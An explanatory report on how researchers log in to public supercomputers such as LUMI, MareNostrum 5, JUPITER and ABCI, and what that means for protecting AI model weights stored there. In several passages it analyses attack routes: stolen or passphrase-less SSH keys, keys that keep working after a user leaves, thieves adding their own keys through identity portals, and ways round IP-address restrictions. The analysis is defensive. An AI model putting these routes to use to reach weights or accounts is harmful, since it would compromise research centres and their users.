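# How users log in to European and Japanese public supercomputers, and what this means for protecting AI model weights

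## What does it take to log in to a public supercomputer?

A public supercomputer is a very large computer that one or more governments fund and that researchers from many universities, institutes and companies share. The researchers work on it over the internet from their own laptops, mostly through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that gives them a command line on a remote computer. SSH dates from 1995. *OpenSSH sicher konfigurieren* (Grünter, 2022), written for users of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, explains that SSH's developers wanted to replace older programs such as telnet and rsh, which sent user names and passwords across the network as readable text. SSH encrypts everything that passes between the laptop and the supercomputer. Encryption alone doesn't verify who is using the laptop, so supercomputing centres check this in several different ways.

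Some of these machines are also used to train AI models, including national language models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights are ordinary files on storage that project members access by logging in, so the login is part of whatever protection they have.

### The machines

Five machines serve as the main examples. LUMI is in Finland, where the national computing centre, CSC, runs it. MareNostrum 5 is at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), and its hosting consortium consists of Spain, Portugal and Türkiye. Vicente (2025), in *MareNostrum 5 System and Support*, puts the machine's peak performance at 315 petaflops (315 million billion calculations a second), of which 260 come from the partition with accelerator chips.

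Two of the five machines are at Jülich: JUWELS, which has run since July 2018, and its successor, JUPITER. JUPITER started in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which suit both simulations and AI training, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), the European body that paid half the cost. Gauss-Allianz's *Forschungszentrum Jülich (FZJ)*, an entry in a directory of German computing centres that postdates JUPITER's start, lists both machines. The fifth machine, ABCI 3.0, belongs to Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

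| Machine | Operator | Country | Status in late 2026 | Kind of credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | CSC | Finland | In service | SSH key registered through a web portal; SSH certificate for some projects |
| MareNostrum 5 | BSC | Spain | In service | Password, to which users can add an SSH key |
| JUWELS | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Germany | Still running in September 2025; unclear since | SSH key, on an account from the centre's portal |
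| JUPITER | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Germany | In service since September 2025 | SSH key, on an account from the centre's portal |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | Japan | In service since January 2025 | SSH key, by way of an access server |

An SSH key is a pair of files that a user proves their identity with. An SSH certificate is a public key that a trusted authority has signed, along with a username and an expiry time. An access server is a machine that users must go through to reach the supercomputer.

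### From an approved project to a first job

Take a researcher who wants to run a large calculation. She needs a project before anything else: an approved allocation of computing time, with a leader, a list of members and shared storage. Jülich admits nobody without one, and Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Getting access to systems* makes membership of an active project the condition for using any of its machines. Who approves the project varies. On JUPITER, German reviewers hand out half of the computing time and EuroHPC governs the other half, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Current Status and Future Directions* (2024); the German half is free of charge. In Japan, ABCI reviews each application against its terms of use and then charges for the time. Applicants buy at least 1,000 "points" at the outset. (These details come from the manual for the previous machine, ABCI 2.0.)

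If a colleague already leads a project, the researcher only has to join it. Aalto University tells its staff that only the leader of a LUMI project manages its user list, and that the leader can add people directly or send them an invitation link.

The user next needs an account, meaning a user name on the machine. Accounts are personal. BSC forbids users of *MareNostrum 5* to pass their accounts on, and if somebody else on the project needs access, the project manager must request it. ABCI likewise does not let a company share one account among its employees.

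The researcher then needs a credential to present each time she connects. On LUMI this is normally an SSH key. She generates a key pair on her laptop and registers the public key through a web portal, then receives her username by email within a couple of hours. After that she can log in with a single command, `ssh -i <path-to-private-key> <username>@lumi.csc.fi`.

The command takes her to a login node, a computer reachable from outside where users prepare work and submit it to the supercomputer. *Supercomputing Building Blocks*, a teaching text, describes many people using a login node at the same time to write code, compile it and launch jobs. Login nodes are few compared with the rest of the machine. The 2024 plan for JUPITER had 23 of them for some 6,000 nodes in its main accelerated part. On MareNostrum 5, outside networks can reach only the login nodes.

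Her calculation runs elsewhere, on compute nodes, which users normally reach only through a scheduler. This program queues everybody's jobs and starts each one when enough of the machine is free. She submits a short script stating which program to run, on how many nodes and for how long. LUMI and JUPITER both use a scheduler called Slurm. On LUMI, users cannot open an SSH session on a compute node because several users may share one, as the support staff explain in *Exercises 1* (2026), from a LUMI training course. Slurm confines each user to their allotted part of the node, and a direct SSH login would bypass that limit.

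The job writes its results to shared storage, a file system that both login nodes and compute nodes can read. On ABCI, each user has a home directory and each project (which ABCI calls a "group") has its own directory. If the job trained a model, the weights will typically be in the project's directory.

### Identity, authentication and authorisation

Three questions came up on the way to that first job, and it is worth keeping them apart.

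A centre, or a university on its behalf, establishes who a person is when they open an account, and perhaps never checks their identity again. Authentication happens at every login, when whoever is connecting proves that they are the account holder. Authorisation determines what the account may then do, including which jobs it can submit and which directories it can read. It depends mostly on project membership.

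Under ABCI's rules, one person can have several accounts, and one account can carry several sets of rights. Someone who works for two companies may hold an account for each employer, while someone with two research themes at one company has a single account that belongs to two groups. Rights can also run out while the credential still works. When an ABCI group has used all its points, the system rejects new jobs and puts queued ones into an error state, but that rule does not stop members from logging in and copying files.

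A university may have checked a researcher's passport before vouching for her, but that check does not help if a thief later copies her SSH key, because the failure is in authentication. The thief can also do everything she is authorised to do.

### How an SSH key login works

A researcher first runs a program called `ssh-keygen` on her laptop to create two files, a public key and a private key. RWTH Aachen's course text *Connecting to a remote HPC system* describes the public key as safe to upload to websites such as GitHub. The private key should never leave the laptop.

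The supercomputer needs a list of which public keys to accept for each account. Traditionally, this is a text file called `authorized_keys` in the user's home directory. Users can edit it themselves. On MareNostrum 5, according to *SSH Public Key Authentication*, they log in once with a password and add their key with a single command. But an intruder who gets into an account can also add a key, and then come back whenever they like. Many centres therefore ignore the file and keep the list in a central register, including LUMI and HoreKa, the supercomputer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). This is easy to get wrong. In January 2026, the team behind the NEMO cluster in Freiburg discovered that its login nodes had been accepting keys from both the central register and users' own files, according to NEMO's *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (2026).

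When the researcher connects, the laptop and the login node first agree on a secret with which to encrypt the session. The node also proves its own identity, with a key pair that belongs to the machine. On the first visit her laptop has no record of that key, so it displays a short fingerprint and asks whether to go on. She ought to compare the fingerprint with the one the centre publishes. (Plenty of people just type "yes".)

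Her laptop then sends her user name and a public key. If the key is on the list, the laptop must produce a signature, which is a number that only the holder of the matching private key can compute. The signed data includes her user name and an identifier unique to this connection, so nobody can reuse a signature recorded from an earlier connection.

In RSA, the oldest key type in common use, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. The private key is a number *d* chosen so that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The laptop condenses the data into a number *m*, computes *s* = *m*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n* (the remainder after dividing by *n*) and sends *s*. The login node computes *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* and checks that the result is *m*. Anyone with the public key can do this check, but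 producing the right *s* requires *d*, and the known way to get *d* from the public key is to find *p* and *q*. The newer types, ECDSA and Ed25519, use elliptic curves instead, but the exchange is the same.

Two other components, the passphrase and the key agent, stay entirely on the user's laptop. The passphrase encrypts the private key file, so a thief who copies the file must also guess the passphrase. The key agent is a small program that saves the user from typing the passphrase repeatedly. The user unlocks the key once, and the agent keeps it in memory and signs with it on request.

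### What the login node cannot check

The login node receives only a signature. The signature is equally valid whether the key has a twelve-character passphrase or none, because the key is decrypted earlier, on another computer. A copy of the key on a stranger's computer also produces valid signatures. LuxProvide, which runs Luxembourg's supercomputer MeluXina, describes a key pair as tied to a specific machine such as a laptop. But the key is a file that can be copied without leaving a trace in the original, so only the user's good habits keep it on that machine.

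KIT's *Using SSH Keys* says that many users choose a weak passphrase or none, and that a thief can use an unprotected key at once. It adds that traditional keys have no expiry date, so people keep the same pair for years and lose track of the machines that accept it. A centre can restrict a key to certain internet addresses, which would stop most thieves, but most users never set this up.

Centres can only make rules about protecting keys with passphrases. LUMI instructs its users to choose a passphrase of at least 8 characters, preferably 12, according to its *SSH authentication*. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich threatens to ban anyone who logs in to its terrabyte system from outside with an unprotected key, though it is unclear how LRZ would detect one. The MareNostrum 5 teaching text, *SSH Public Key Authentication*, instructs readers to skip the passphrase for convenience.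 The intruders who broke into several European supercomputers in 2020, including JUWELS, got in through accounts whose keys had empty passphrases, according to RWTH Aachen.

This explains why competent people disagree about whether keys are safer than passwords. TU Darmstadt's *Upload of and Login by ssh Public Key* (2025) recommends keys because a password has to travel to the server and can be intercepted on the way, while a key login requires the user to have a file and know a passphrase. LRZ's *ssh* guide strongly discourages keys because they can be stolen. Darmstadt is right about the protocol, but a key login requires a passphrase only if the user has set one, and the server can't enforce that. This is a large part of the case for a second factor, such as a one-time password or a hardware key, which a thief doesn't get by copying the key file.

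### Stealing a key and breaking one

An attacker could in principle calculate the private key from the public key instead of stealing it. The difficulty depends on the key's type and length. According to its manual, ABCI accepts RSA keys of at least 2048 bits, ECDSA keys of 256, 384 or 521 bits, and Ed25519 keys. LUMI accepts only 4096-bit RSA and Ed25519 keys, and recommends Ed25519. Bit counts are not comparable across key types, since a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard to break by published methods as a 3072-bit RSA key.

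The public record for factoring a general RSA number is 896 bits. Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic set the record on 19 September 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can multiply them to check the result. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

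From 896 bits to 2048 is much further than it sounds. The work in the best published factoring method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *n*)<sup>2/3</sup>),

and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, uses this formula to estimate that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder than Weis's number. That comes to around a trillion GPU-years. The figure is only an order of magnitude, since the formula leaves out memory and other practical limits. By the same formula LUMI's 4096-bit keys are harder again by a factor of nearly a trillion. Nobody who wants to get into a supercomputer would go about it this way when they could copy an unprotected file from a student's laptop.

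That judgement rests on published methods, and news from December 2026 qualifies it. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods built on different mathematics, and pointed to recent discoveries by AI companies. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Every key type that ABCI and LUMI accept uses one of the two.

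Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials agree, although researchers expect the attacks to improve.

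If such an attack became practical against login keys, an attacker would need only the public key, which people have often posted on GitHub, and a passphrase would be no defence. Centres could respond by replacing the keys, because a forged signature is useful only while the login node accepts the key behind it. Recorded traffic is a harder problem, because replacing login keys would not protect it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If the encryption of an SSH session proved breakable, anyone who had recorded model weights leaving a supercomputer could read them.

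## How does a university login become an account on LUMI?

Eleven countries and EuroHPC share LUMI in proportion to what each paid, and each chooses the researchers who use its share. Those researchers already have university logins, so LUMI relies on universities to establish who they are. It relies on national bodies called resource allocators to choose who may use the machine. The account comes at the end of a chain of organisations, each of which trusts the one before it.

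### The organisations in the chain

A user first logs in through the same university page that staff use for email. The university acts as an identity provider, which means it checks the person's login and vouches for them to other websites. Most countries have a national identity federation, an agreement under which many services accept logins from many identity providers. Denmark's federation is WAYF and Sweden's is SWAMID.

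eduGAIN connects the national federations, so that a Danish login can work on a Finnish service. Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*, count 83 federations, 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 services in eduGAIN at the end of 2025. Passwords do not pass through it. It distributes a signed list of members, with each one's web address and the public key for checking its messages. A service can then verify a statement from a university it has never dealt with.

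GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, runs eduGAIN's central services and MyAccessID, which links university logins to European supercomputers. A supercomputing centre could connect to eduGAIN directly, but eduGAIN sets no minimum for what a university must reveal about its users. According to MyAccessID UK's *FAQ*, many British universities send only an opaque code, or nothing consistent. A centre needs at least a name and an email address. MyAccessID enforces a minimum set of details and gives each user a permanent identifier that is the same on every connected machine.

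MyAccessID only identifies users, so a separate allocation system called Puhuri manages what they may use. The Nordic countries and Estonia developed Puhuri with LUMI as its main customer. Its central database records each project, its members and its computing hours.

### From invitation to username

For example, a researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark might join a project for which a colleague has won time on LUMI. The Danish allocator, DeiC, creates the project in its portal, and she receives an invitation by email. The link takes her to MyAccessID, where she enters the name of her university and then logs in on the university's own page with her usual password.

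Aalborg then sends MyAccessID a signed statement containing her name, email address, affiliation and a unique identifier. She accepts the terms of both MyAccessID and LUMI. LUMI's terms of use require an email address from the user's own organisation (LUMI, 2026). Then she pastes her public SSH key into her MyAccessID profile.

The user has to choose the same university login every time they log in. If they choose a different one, MyAccessID creates a second identity that Puhuri has no record of, and they get "all kinds of strange error messages", according to the LUMI User Support Team's *Getting Access to LUMI*.

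*LUMI Integration to Puhuri* (Adomeit, Engström and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSC, which runs LUMI, automated the remaining steps. A script at CSC fetches new users, projects and allocations from Puhuri on a schedule. CSC's identity system then creates a local account, emails the username to the user, and copies everything to a directory that LUMI reads. A second script sends the username back to Puhuri so that the national portals can show it. According to Puhuri's *Adding SSH key to MyAccessID profile*, a new key takes one to two hours to arrive, presumably because each script runs only at set times.

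| Who vouches | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| University | MyAccessID | That this person has just logged in; her name, email, affiliation and identifier; sometimes how well it checked her identity |
| MyAccessID | Puhuri and the portals | A permanent identifier for her, the university's details, and the SSH keys she has registered |
| National allocator | Puhuri | That the project exists, who belongs to it and in what role, and how many hours it has |
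| Puhuri | CSC | All of the above, combined |
| CSC | LUMI's login nodes | Her username, her projects and her public keys |

No single organisation checks the whole list. DeiC has probably never seen her passport, and Aalborg may not know that she has joined a LUMI project. CSC treats Puhuri's records as authoritative and changes its own to match.

### Eleven portals for one machine

LUMI lists eleven portals for its twelve allocators, which are eleven countries, including Denmark, and EuroHPC. Belgium, Iceland and the Netherlands share a portal. EuroHPC has two, because projects it has approved since 15 April 2026 go through the new EuroHPC Federation Platform.

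Sweden kept SUPR, a national portal that dates from 2011, because Swedish researchers already knew it and most of them would also have projects on Swedish machines. A user links her MyAccessID identity to her SUPR account once. SUPR stores the identifier, and a script regularly compares its member lists with Puhuri's and corrects differences.

Finland does not use Puhuri for its own share of LUMI. CSC manages Finnish projects in its internal system, and their members sign in and register keys through its portal, MyCSC. Someone who joins both a Finnish project and a Czech one can end up with two LUMI accounts unless they link their MyCSC account to MyAccessID. When LUMI changed its terms in April 2026, people with two accounts had to accept the new terms twice. Anyone revoking such a person's access also has to check for both accounts.

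The portals' own login rules matter too, because project leaders can add members there. In 2021 SUPR let people without a Swedish university login use an email address and password. It required a second factor only from staff and from leaders of projects with sensitive data. A thief who took over a project leader's portal account could try to add an accomplice to the project. The accomplice would then register with a real university login and his own key, so his LUMI account would look like any other new member's.

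### The outage of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a fault at GÉANT interrupted MyAccessID. LUMI posted a notice at 10:20 Central European time and reported the service fully restored at 19:00. According to LUMI's *MyAccessID Login Temporarily Unavailable* (2025), users lost access to the Puhuri portals, LUMI's web interface, and the service that issues credentials for LUMI-O, a separate data store. Command-line logins were unaffected.

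The reason is in the 2021 design by Adomeit and colleagues, which describes two ways of logging in over SSH. In one, which CSC was still investigating, the login node responds to a connection attempt with a web link or QR code. The user opens it in a browser, logs in at her university and approves the session. Every login would then need the university, MyAccessID and CSC's own login service to be working.

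The other way is the ordinary key login, which skips all those steps. The login node uses LUMI's existing records to look up the user's public keys and check that her account and project are still valid, without involving the university or MyAccessID.

The federation controls who can register and who can use the web interface, but it is not involved in individual key logins. This let people keep working during the outage, but it also means that a login node receives no update when something changes at the university.

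### When a user leaves

Suppose the Aalborg researcher takes a job elsewhere and the university closes her login the same evening. She can no longer sign in to MyAccessID with it, so she loses the web interface and cannot register new keys. The key she registered last year still works. CSC's 2021 import included her affiliation and a field showing whether her account was active, but the design document marks that field "for future use".

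This is often harmless, and even useful, because researchers change jobs mid-project and still have to finish the work. It is riskier if she left on bad terms or joined a competitor.

Several things can end her access. The project leader can remove her. Regular projects last a year at most, and LUMI closes accounts that have no project. It also closes accounts that nobody has used for several months, but that rule doesn't affect someone who logs in every week.

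LUMI has made all its users sign in again once, in April 2026, when they had to accept new terms by the 12th of the month or lose access. The purpose was to update its rules on export restrictions, not to find people who had changed jobs. But anyone whose university login had closed would have failed at the sign-in page, unless they had linked another identity to their MyAccessID account. According to e-INFRA CZ's *How to Get Access*, users of the Czech research infrastructure must log in periodically through their home organisation to renew their accounts. Regular renewal like this would limit how long a former employee's key keeps working.

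### When somebody steals a university account

Suppose she stays in her job but a thief gets her university password, and the university requires nothing else to log in. He can then use LUMI's web interface without her SSH key. It gives him a command line on a login node, in a browser tab, and a file browser for uploading and downloading files in all her projects' directories. The support team warns that the file browser handles very large files poorly.

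The thief can also prolong his access by adding his own public key to her MyAccessID profile, which takes an hour or two to reach LUMI. If the university discovers the theft and resets her password, he loses the web interface, but the 2021 design implies that his key keeps working until someone deletes it. This is an inference from the design, not a report of a known incident. After a theft, someone therefore has to check the list of keys as well as change the password.

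CSC can block the account itself if it hears about the problem. MyAccessID UK describes reports going the other way, with the project leader or the computing centre noticing misuse and alerting the university. But if a university password is stolen, the university is likely to know first. eduGAIN's members can sign up to Sirtfi, a set of commitments on handling security incidents and cooperating with one another on them. Kremers and colleagues report that 1,418 identity providers, or 23%, had done so by the end of 2025. The national federations are easier to reach. In eduGAIN's latest check of their security contacts, 81 out of 83 passed.

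A second factor at the university would stop a thief who has only a password. Puhuri's operators told GÉANT in a questionnaire that they did not yet require a second factor but would in future. LUMI had had a little over 7,000 users at the time.

### How well does anyone check who the user is?

Everything so far assumes that the university login belongs to a real, known person. Identity assurance is how strongly a service has checked this. A professor's account is usually based on an employment contract and an identity document. The same university may do much lighter checks before giving accounts to visitors or people taking an online course. CSC's *Strong identification* lists both as cases where a Finnish university login may not provide enough assurance.

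LUMI has legal reasons to care who its users are. In its export rules, LUMI (2026) classes its hardware as dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so export restrictions apply to its services. In July 2022 LUMI's director, Pekka Manninen, wrote to universities asking for their cooperation. He referred to the global political situation and the need to trust "the identity and background of LUMI users" in the letter, which accompanies Puhuri's *Identity providers role in building trustworthy AAI services*.

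Puhuri asked universities to add two assurances from a standard called the REFEDS Assurance Framework to the statement they send at each login. One is that the user's identifier is unique and the university will never reassign it to someone else. The other is that the university has checked the user's identity to at least the "medium" level.

One university broke the uniqueness rule by sending duplicate identifiers, and a user there complained of being able to "login as another user". *The journey to knowing your users* (Sjöström and Adomeit, 2023) describes this case with the university's name changed. Of the other universities that contacted Sjöström and Adomeit, one kept no record of how it had checked people's identities, and another had been sending the wrong values by mistake.

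Puhuri planned to shut out users without these assurances from 1 March 2023. As the date approached, only about 15% of identity providers were sending them. Users protested when the warning messages appeared, and LUMI postponed the deadline. By mid-2023, 78 of 308 European identity providers (25%) vouched for medium or high assurance. By October, 88 of 393 (22%) did, according to *The journey to knowing your users* (Adomeit, 2023), a later version of the same talk.

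Universities were understandably slow. The framework defines its levels by pointing to other frameworks, and administrators struggled to turn that into instructions for a help desk. A university might also have only a handful of LUMI users among tens of thousands of accounts. WAYF's *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions* sensibly suggests checking only the people who need LUMI and marking their records. Aalborg University has a web page for this. Staff log in to the university and then to MitID, Denmark's national electronic ID, and the university uses the national identity number from MitID to confirm that the account is theirs.

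It is hard to tell how strictly LUMI enforces the rule today. Puhuri's operators wrote in one answer to the GÉANT questionnaire that users need medium or high assurance, but in another that this "will be mandatory".

### What a passport check adds

Puhuri's *MyAccessID account registration* gives two alternatives for people who can't log in through a university. They can use a national electronic ID through eIDAS, the EU's scheme for recognising such IDs across borders, or eduID Sweden, where anyone can open an account with an email address and then strengthen it with an identity check. Puhuri does not accept social media logins.

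CSC offers a passport check for its own services. The user photographs her passport with a phone app, which also reads the chip inside, and her assurance level rises to "high". Finns can use their online bank login instead. CSC requires at least medium assurance for its supercomputer Roihu, so some people can't get in without one of these checks.

LUMI's identity checks have been less settled. An undated draft of LUMI's user guide says passport-based checking is "currently not available", and GÉANT's *MyAccessID* says identity verification is still in a pilot phase. The EuroHPC Federation Platform is stricter. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, connects its machines to the platform, and its *EFP Account* says users must verify their MyAccessID identity with a passport. The platform also accepts national electronic IDs, according to *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and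 link with EOSC AAI)* (Öster, 2025).

A passport check makes it much harder to register under an invented name, and it no longer matters whether the university kept good records. The check doesn't protect against a stolen university password or SSH key, because the thief inherits the account owner's verified status.

### Is the chain as weak as its weakest university?

Federation lets a centre rely on universities, which already know who works for them. Without it, the centre would have to create guest accounts for people from hundreds of institutions, check each person itself, and find out when they change jobs. People who need a local account at IT4Innovations, for example, must send a digitally signed email, and according to IT4Innovations' *General FAQ*, those with a certain kind of personal certificate must add a passport or similar document. In Britain, Bristol and Cambridge chose MyAccessID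 for their national AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn, so that they could admit outside users without building their own identity system.

However, a centre that accepts logins from other institutions is exposed to their security mistakes. According to Puhuri's technical guide, MyAccessID automatically integrates every identity provider in eduGAIN, of which there are now more than 6,000. Some will have help desks that reset passwords without checking the caller's identity.

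The objection is right, but that number overstates the problem. A stolen login from a university with no LUMI users gives no access to any project, because no project lists its owner as a member. A project's risk depends on the universities its own members come from. Suppose a project has ten members, and each has a 2% chance of having their university account stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. The 2% is invented for illustration, but the risk grows with every member the project leader adds.

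Universities and other employers can also reduce this risk. The European weather centre, ECMWF, blocks its staff from MyAccessID unless they have asked for permission, so most stolen ECMWF passwords would be useless on LUMI.

Local accounts would still depend on universities, because a centre that issues its own passwords will often send the reset link to the user's university mailbox. A thief who controls the university account can usually read that mailbox too.

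I would worry at least as much about the middle of the chain.

There are fewer central services than university login systems, but users from all the universities depend on each central service. More than 10,000 people had registered through Puhuri's login service for LUMI by the end of 2025. For most of them, MyAccessID supplies the keys and Puhuri supplies the project memberships. An intruder who could alter those records could add a key to any of these accounts, and CSC's scripts would deliver it to LUMI within hours unless somebody noticed.

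## How do MareNostrum 5 and the Jülich machines admit their users?

The Barcelona and Jülich centres keep their own lists of users, so their chains are shorter than LUMI's, but they must get a first credential to strangers who may never visit. BSC issues a password, while Jülich has users upload a key through a web portal, along with the internet addresses they will connect from.

### A password first on MareNostrum 5

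In November 2024, a training school on SIESTA, a program for simulating materials, used MareNostrum 5. Participants were to receive their BSC credentials at their institutional email addresses on the Monday morning, with their accounts already active (SIESTA, 2024). BSC's accounts are personal and non-transferable, so the organisers could not share one login among the participants.

Anyone who could read a participant's mailbox that morning could have logged in first, which is a good reason for BSC's rule that users must change their first password. A new user logs in to the machine `transfer1` with her existing credentials, runs `passwd` and chooses a new password, which BSC says takes effect about five minutes later. The University of Stuttgart's *Using MareNostrum*, user notes with updates up to March 2026, still lists `transfer1` as the place to manage passwords.

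MareNostrum 5 has eight login nodes that accept connections from outside. Two serve the general-purpose partition (`glogin1` and `glogin2`), two serve the partition with accelerator chips (`alogin1` and `alogin2`), and four handle storage and file transfers. BSC reserves two more, `glogin4` and `alogin4`, for its staff, who can reach them only from the centre's internal network or through its VPN (an encrypted connection into that network). The staff nodes can open connections to the internet, but Vicente says that ordinary users' login and compute nodes cannot.

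Users type a password here, so checking the login node's fingerprint on the first visit matters more than it does on LUMI. The Stuttgart notes list the fingerprints to compare. BSC's *SSH (Secure Shell)*, a general guide, tells Windows users to press "Yes" at the first warning and to contact support if it appears again. If the machine were an impostor, a user who pressed "Yes" and typed her password would give the impostor a password it could use on the real machine. A key login would give the impostor much less, since each signature is valid for only one connection.

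Attackers can also guess passwords. BSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which date from the previous machine, MareNostrum 4, explain that a login node bans a user after some failed attempts. The user then has to email support with her IP address. She can check whether a ban is the problem by trying another login node, so each node apparently keeps its own list of bans. An attacker could therefore get a few more guesses on each node. That is still far too few to guess a decent password, but a ban doesn't stop a thief who already has the right one.

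### Who installs the keys in Barcelona?

MareNostrum 5 users can add SSH keys to their own `authorized_keys` file without approval. SSH ignores the file if other people can write to its directory, because a project colleague could otherwise add a key. BSC warns that the login node then prompts for the password. The password evidently keeps working after a user sets up a key, so protecting the key doesn't stop a thief who has the password from logging in.

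BSC was once stricter with some users. Researchers sent to MareNostrum 4 by PRACE, a European partnership that awarded time on large supercomputers, had to upload their public keys to a web portal. Staff then added the keys "after human verification", on weekdays between 7:00 and 18:00, so a key uploaded after 18:00 on a Friday would have waited until Monday morning.

The FAQ does not explain what staff verified. Even a quick check could have caught a key that arrived for the wrong person, and the delay gave the real user some time to notice. But the same FAQ explains how users can fix their own `authorized_keys` files, which suggests that anyone already logged in could add more keys without a check. If so, the verification protected the first login but did little to keep an intruder from returning.

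BSC's guide tells users never to share a private key, but on passphrases it says only that creating a key without one "is possible". The textbook appendix *SSH Public Key Authentication* goes only slightly further by recommending that readers skip the passphrase. A student following either text could end up with a key file that works for anyone who copies it.

The guide is also behind the other centres on key types. Its sample output shows a 2048-bit RSA key, which LUMI would refuse.

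### JuDoor, Jülich's portal

Jülich manages accounts and project membership through a website called JuDoor. The procedure dates from November 2018, when the centre changed how users get access to its machines. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Get an account*, written for an experimental system called DEEP, users first create a JuDoor account and then apply to join projects. DEEP had separate projects for computing time and storage, so users had to join both.

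*Accessing the machines, intro* (Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani, 2025) describes the later steps for a course that uses JURECA, a smaller Jülich machine. Participants follow a link to the course's project on JuDoor, join it, and then sign the usage agreement. Project members must accept the terms of each machine before they can use it.

Next, each participant creates an Ed25519 key pair. The course's command includes the option `-a 100`, which slows each attempt to unlock the private key, so a thief who copied the file would need longer to guess the passphrase. This helps only if there is a passphrase, and the program accepts an empty one. Jülich's rules make a "non-trivial" passphrase mandatory on JUWELS (Alvarez, 2021, *JUWELS (Cluster + Booster)*), but the login node cannot check whether a key has one.

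Participants then paste the public key into JuDoor, once for JURECA and once for JUDAC, the centre's data-transfer system. They can log in within minutes.

### The "from" clause

Jülich also requires each user to state which internet addresses her key may be used from, in a "from" clause placed in front of the public key. Its login nodes can enforce this rule. *JUSUF* (Visser, 2022) lists the clause as a condition of SSH access to the Jülich machine of that name, and the JURECA course tells participants that the centre restricts where they can log in from. JUWELS and JUPITER presumably have the same rule, although Alvarez's 2021 slides for JUWELS mention only the passphrase.

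The login node refuses the key if the address of the incoming connection doesn't match the clause. A thief can't get around this by faking his address, because the login node would send its replies to the faked address instead of to him.

The course works through an example. A participant looks up her address on a website and finds that it is 93.199.55.163. She replaces the second half with zeros and adds "/16", which gives 93.199.0.0/16. An address of this type has 32 binary digits, eight for each of its four numbers, and "/16" means that only the first 16 have to match. The other 16 can take any value, so the range admits

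2<sup>32 − 16</sup> = 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 addresses,

that is, everything from 93.199.0.0 to 93.199.255.255. Keeping the full address would have admitted one.

The finished line in JuDoor starts with `from="93.199.0.0/16,10.0.0.0/8"`, followed by the key. The second range covers nearly 17 million addresses, all of them private addresses that exist only inside local networks. The slides call it a "magic number" and later use it to connect from a login node to a compute node, because that connection comes from inside Jülich's own network. Jülich employees add a third range, 134.94.0.0/16, for the research centre itself.

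If a thief copied her private key, it had no passphrase, and he tried it from a random IPv4 address, he would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being in her range. The clause would stop somebody who collects keys in bulk and tries them all from one rented server. It would also stop an intruder who finds her key on another university's computer and connects from there, unless she has listed that university's addresses. Stolen keys are a familiar problem at Jülich, which had to shut users out after the break-ins of 2020.

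The key file often contains a comment with a user name and computer name, and the SSH settings next to it may include the name of the Jülich machine. A thief who targets her account can work out the address range from her laptop's address instead of picking an address at random. The other addresses in the range probably belong to customers of the same internet provider, and he needs to control only one of their computers. If he has malware on her laptop, he can connect from there instead.

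He could also change the clause. Users register each key and its addresses in JuDoor, so if he can log in there as her, he could presumably add his own key with his own address. Her JuDoor password therefore matters even if she always logs in to the supercomputer with a key.

### Why users widen the range

The course presents the wider range as a way to "make it simpler", probably because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses. If she had registered only 93.199.55.163, she could be locked out the next time her router restarted. A /16 range covers many of the addresses she might get next, though not necessarily all of them. If she also works from an office and a relative's house, she may register a range for each, and three /16 ranges admit 196,608 addresses.

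The supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, HLRS, keeps its login nodes behind a firewall that admits only registered IP addresses. Its *Access and usage models* directs people whose address changes regularly, or who work from several places, to a VPN. This lets the centre keep its list of addresses short. But the VPN becomes another login to protect, because a thief who got through it would appear to be at a permitted address.

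### Jupyter-JSC, the way in through a browser

Jülich users can avoid this work with keys and addresses by using Jupyter-JSC, a website that opens a workspace on the supercomputer in a browser tab. The workspace, JupyterLab, combines a text editor, a file browser, a command line and notebooks that mix code with its results.

According to Visser, a user must have a JuDoor account, a project and a signed usage agreement before she first logs in to Jupyter-JSC. After signing in, she registers for the service, accepts a further agreement and confirms by email. She can then choose a machine, a project and whether to work on a login node or on compute nodes. JSC's slides on the service, which list JUWELS among the options, explain that the site offers only machines that her projects include and whose agreements she has signed. She can also open a remote desktop, which runs on the same node as the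 workspace and closes with it.

Users can work on JURECA entirely through a browser. Strube, Benassou and Kasravi (2024) taught a three-hour course this way, *Bringing Deep Learning Workloads to JSC supercomputers course*. Participants edited and transferred files, submitted jobs and trained a small image classifier without creating an SSH key or looking up their internet address. The timetable allowed 20 minutes for Jupyter-JSC.

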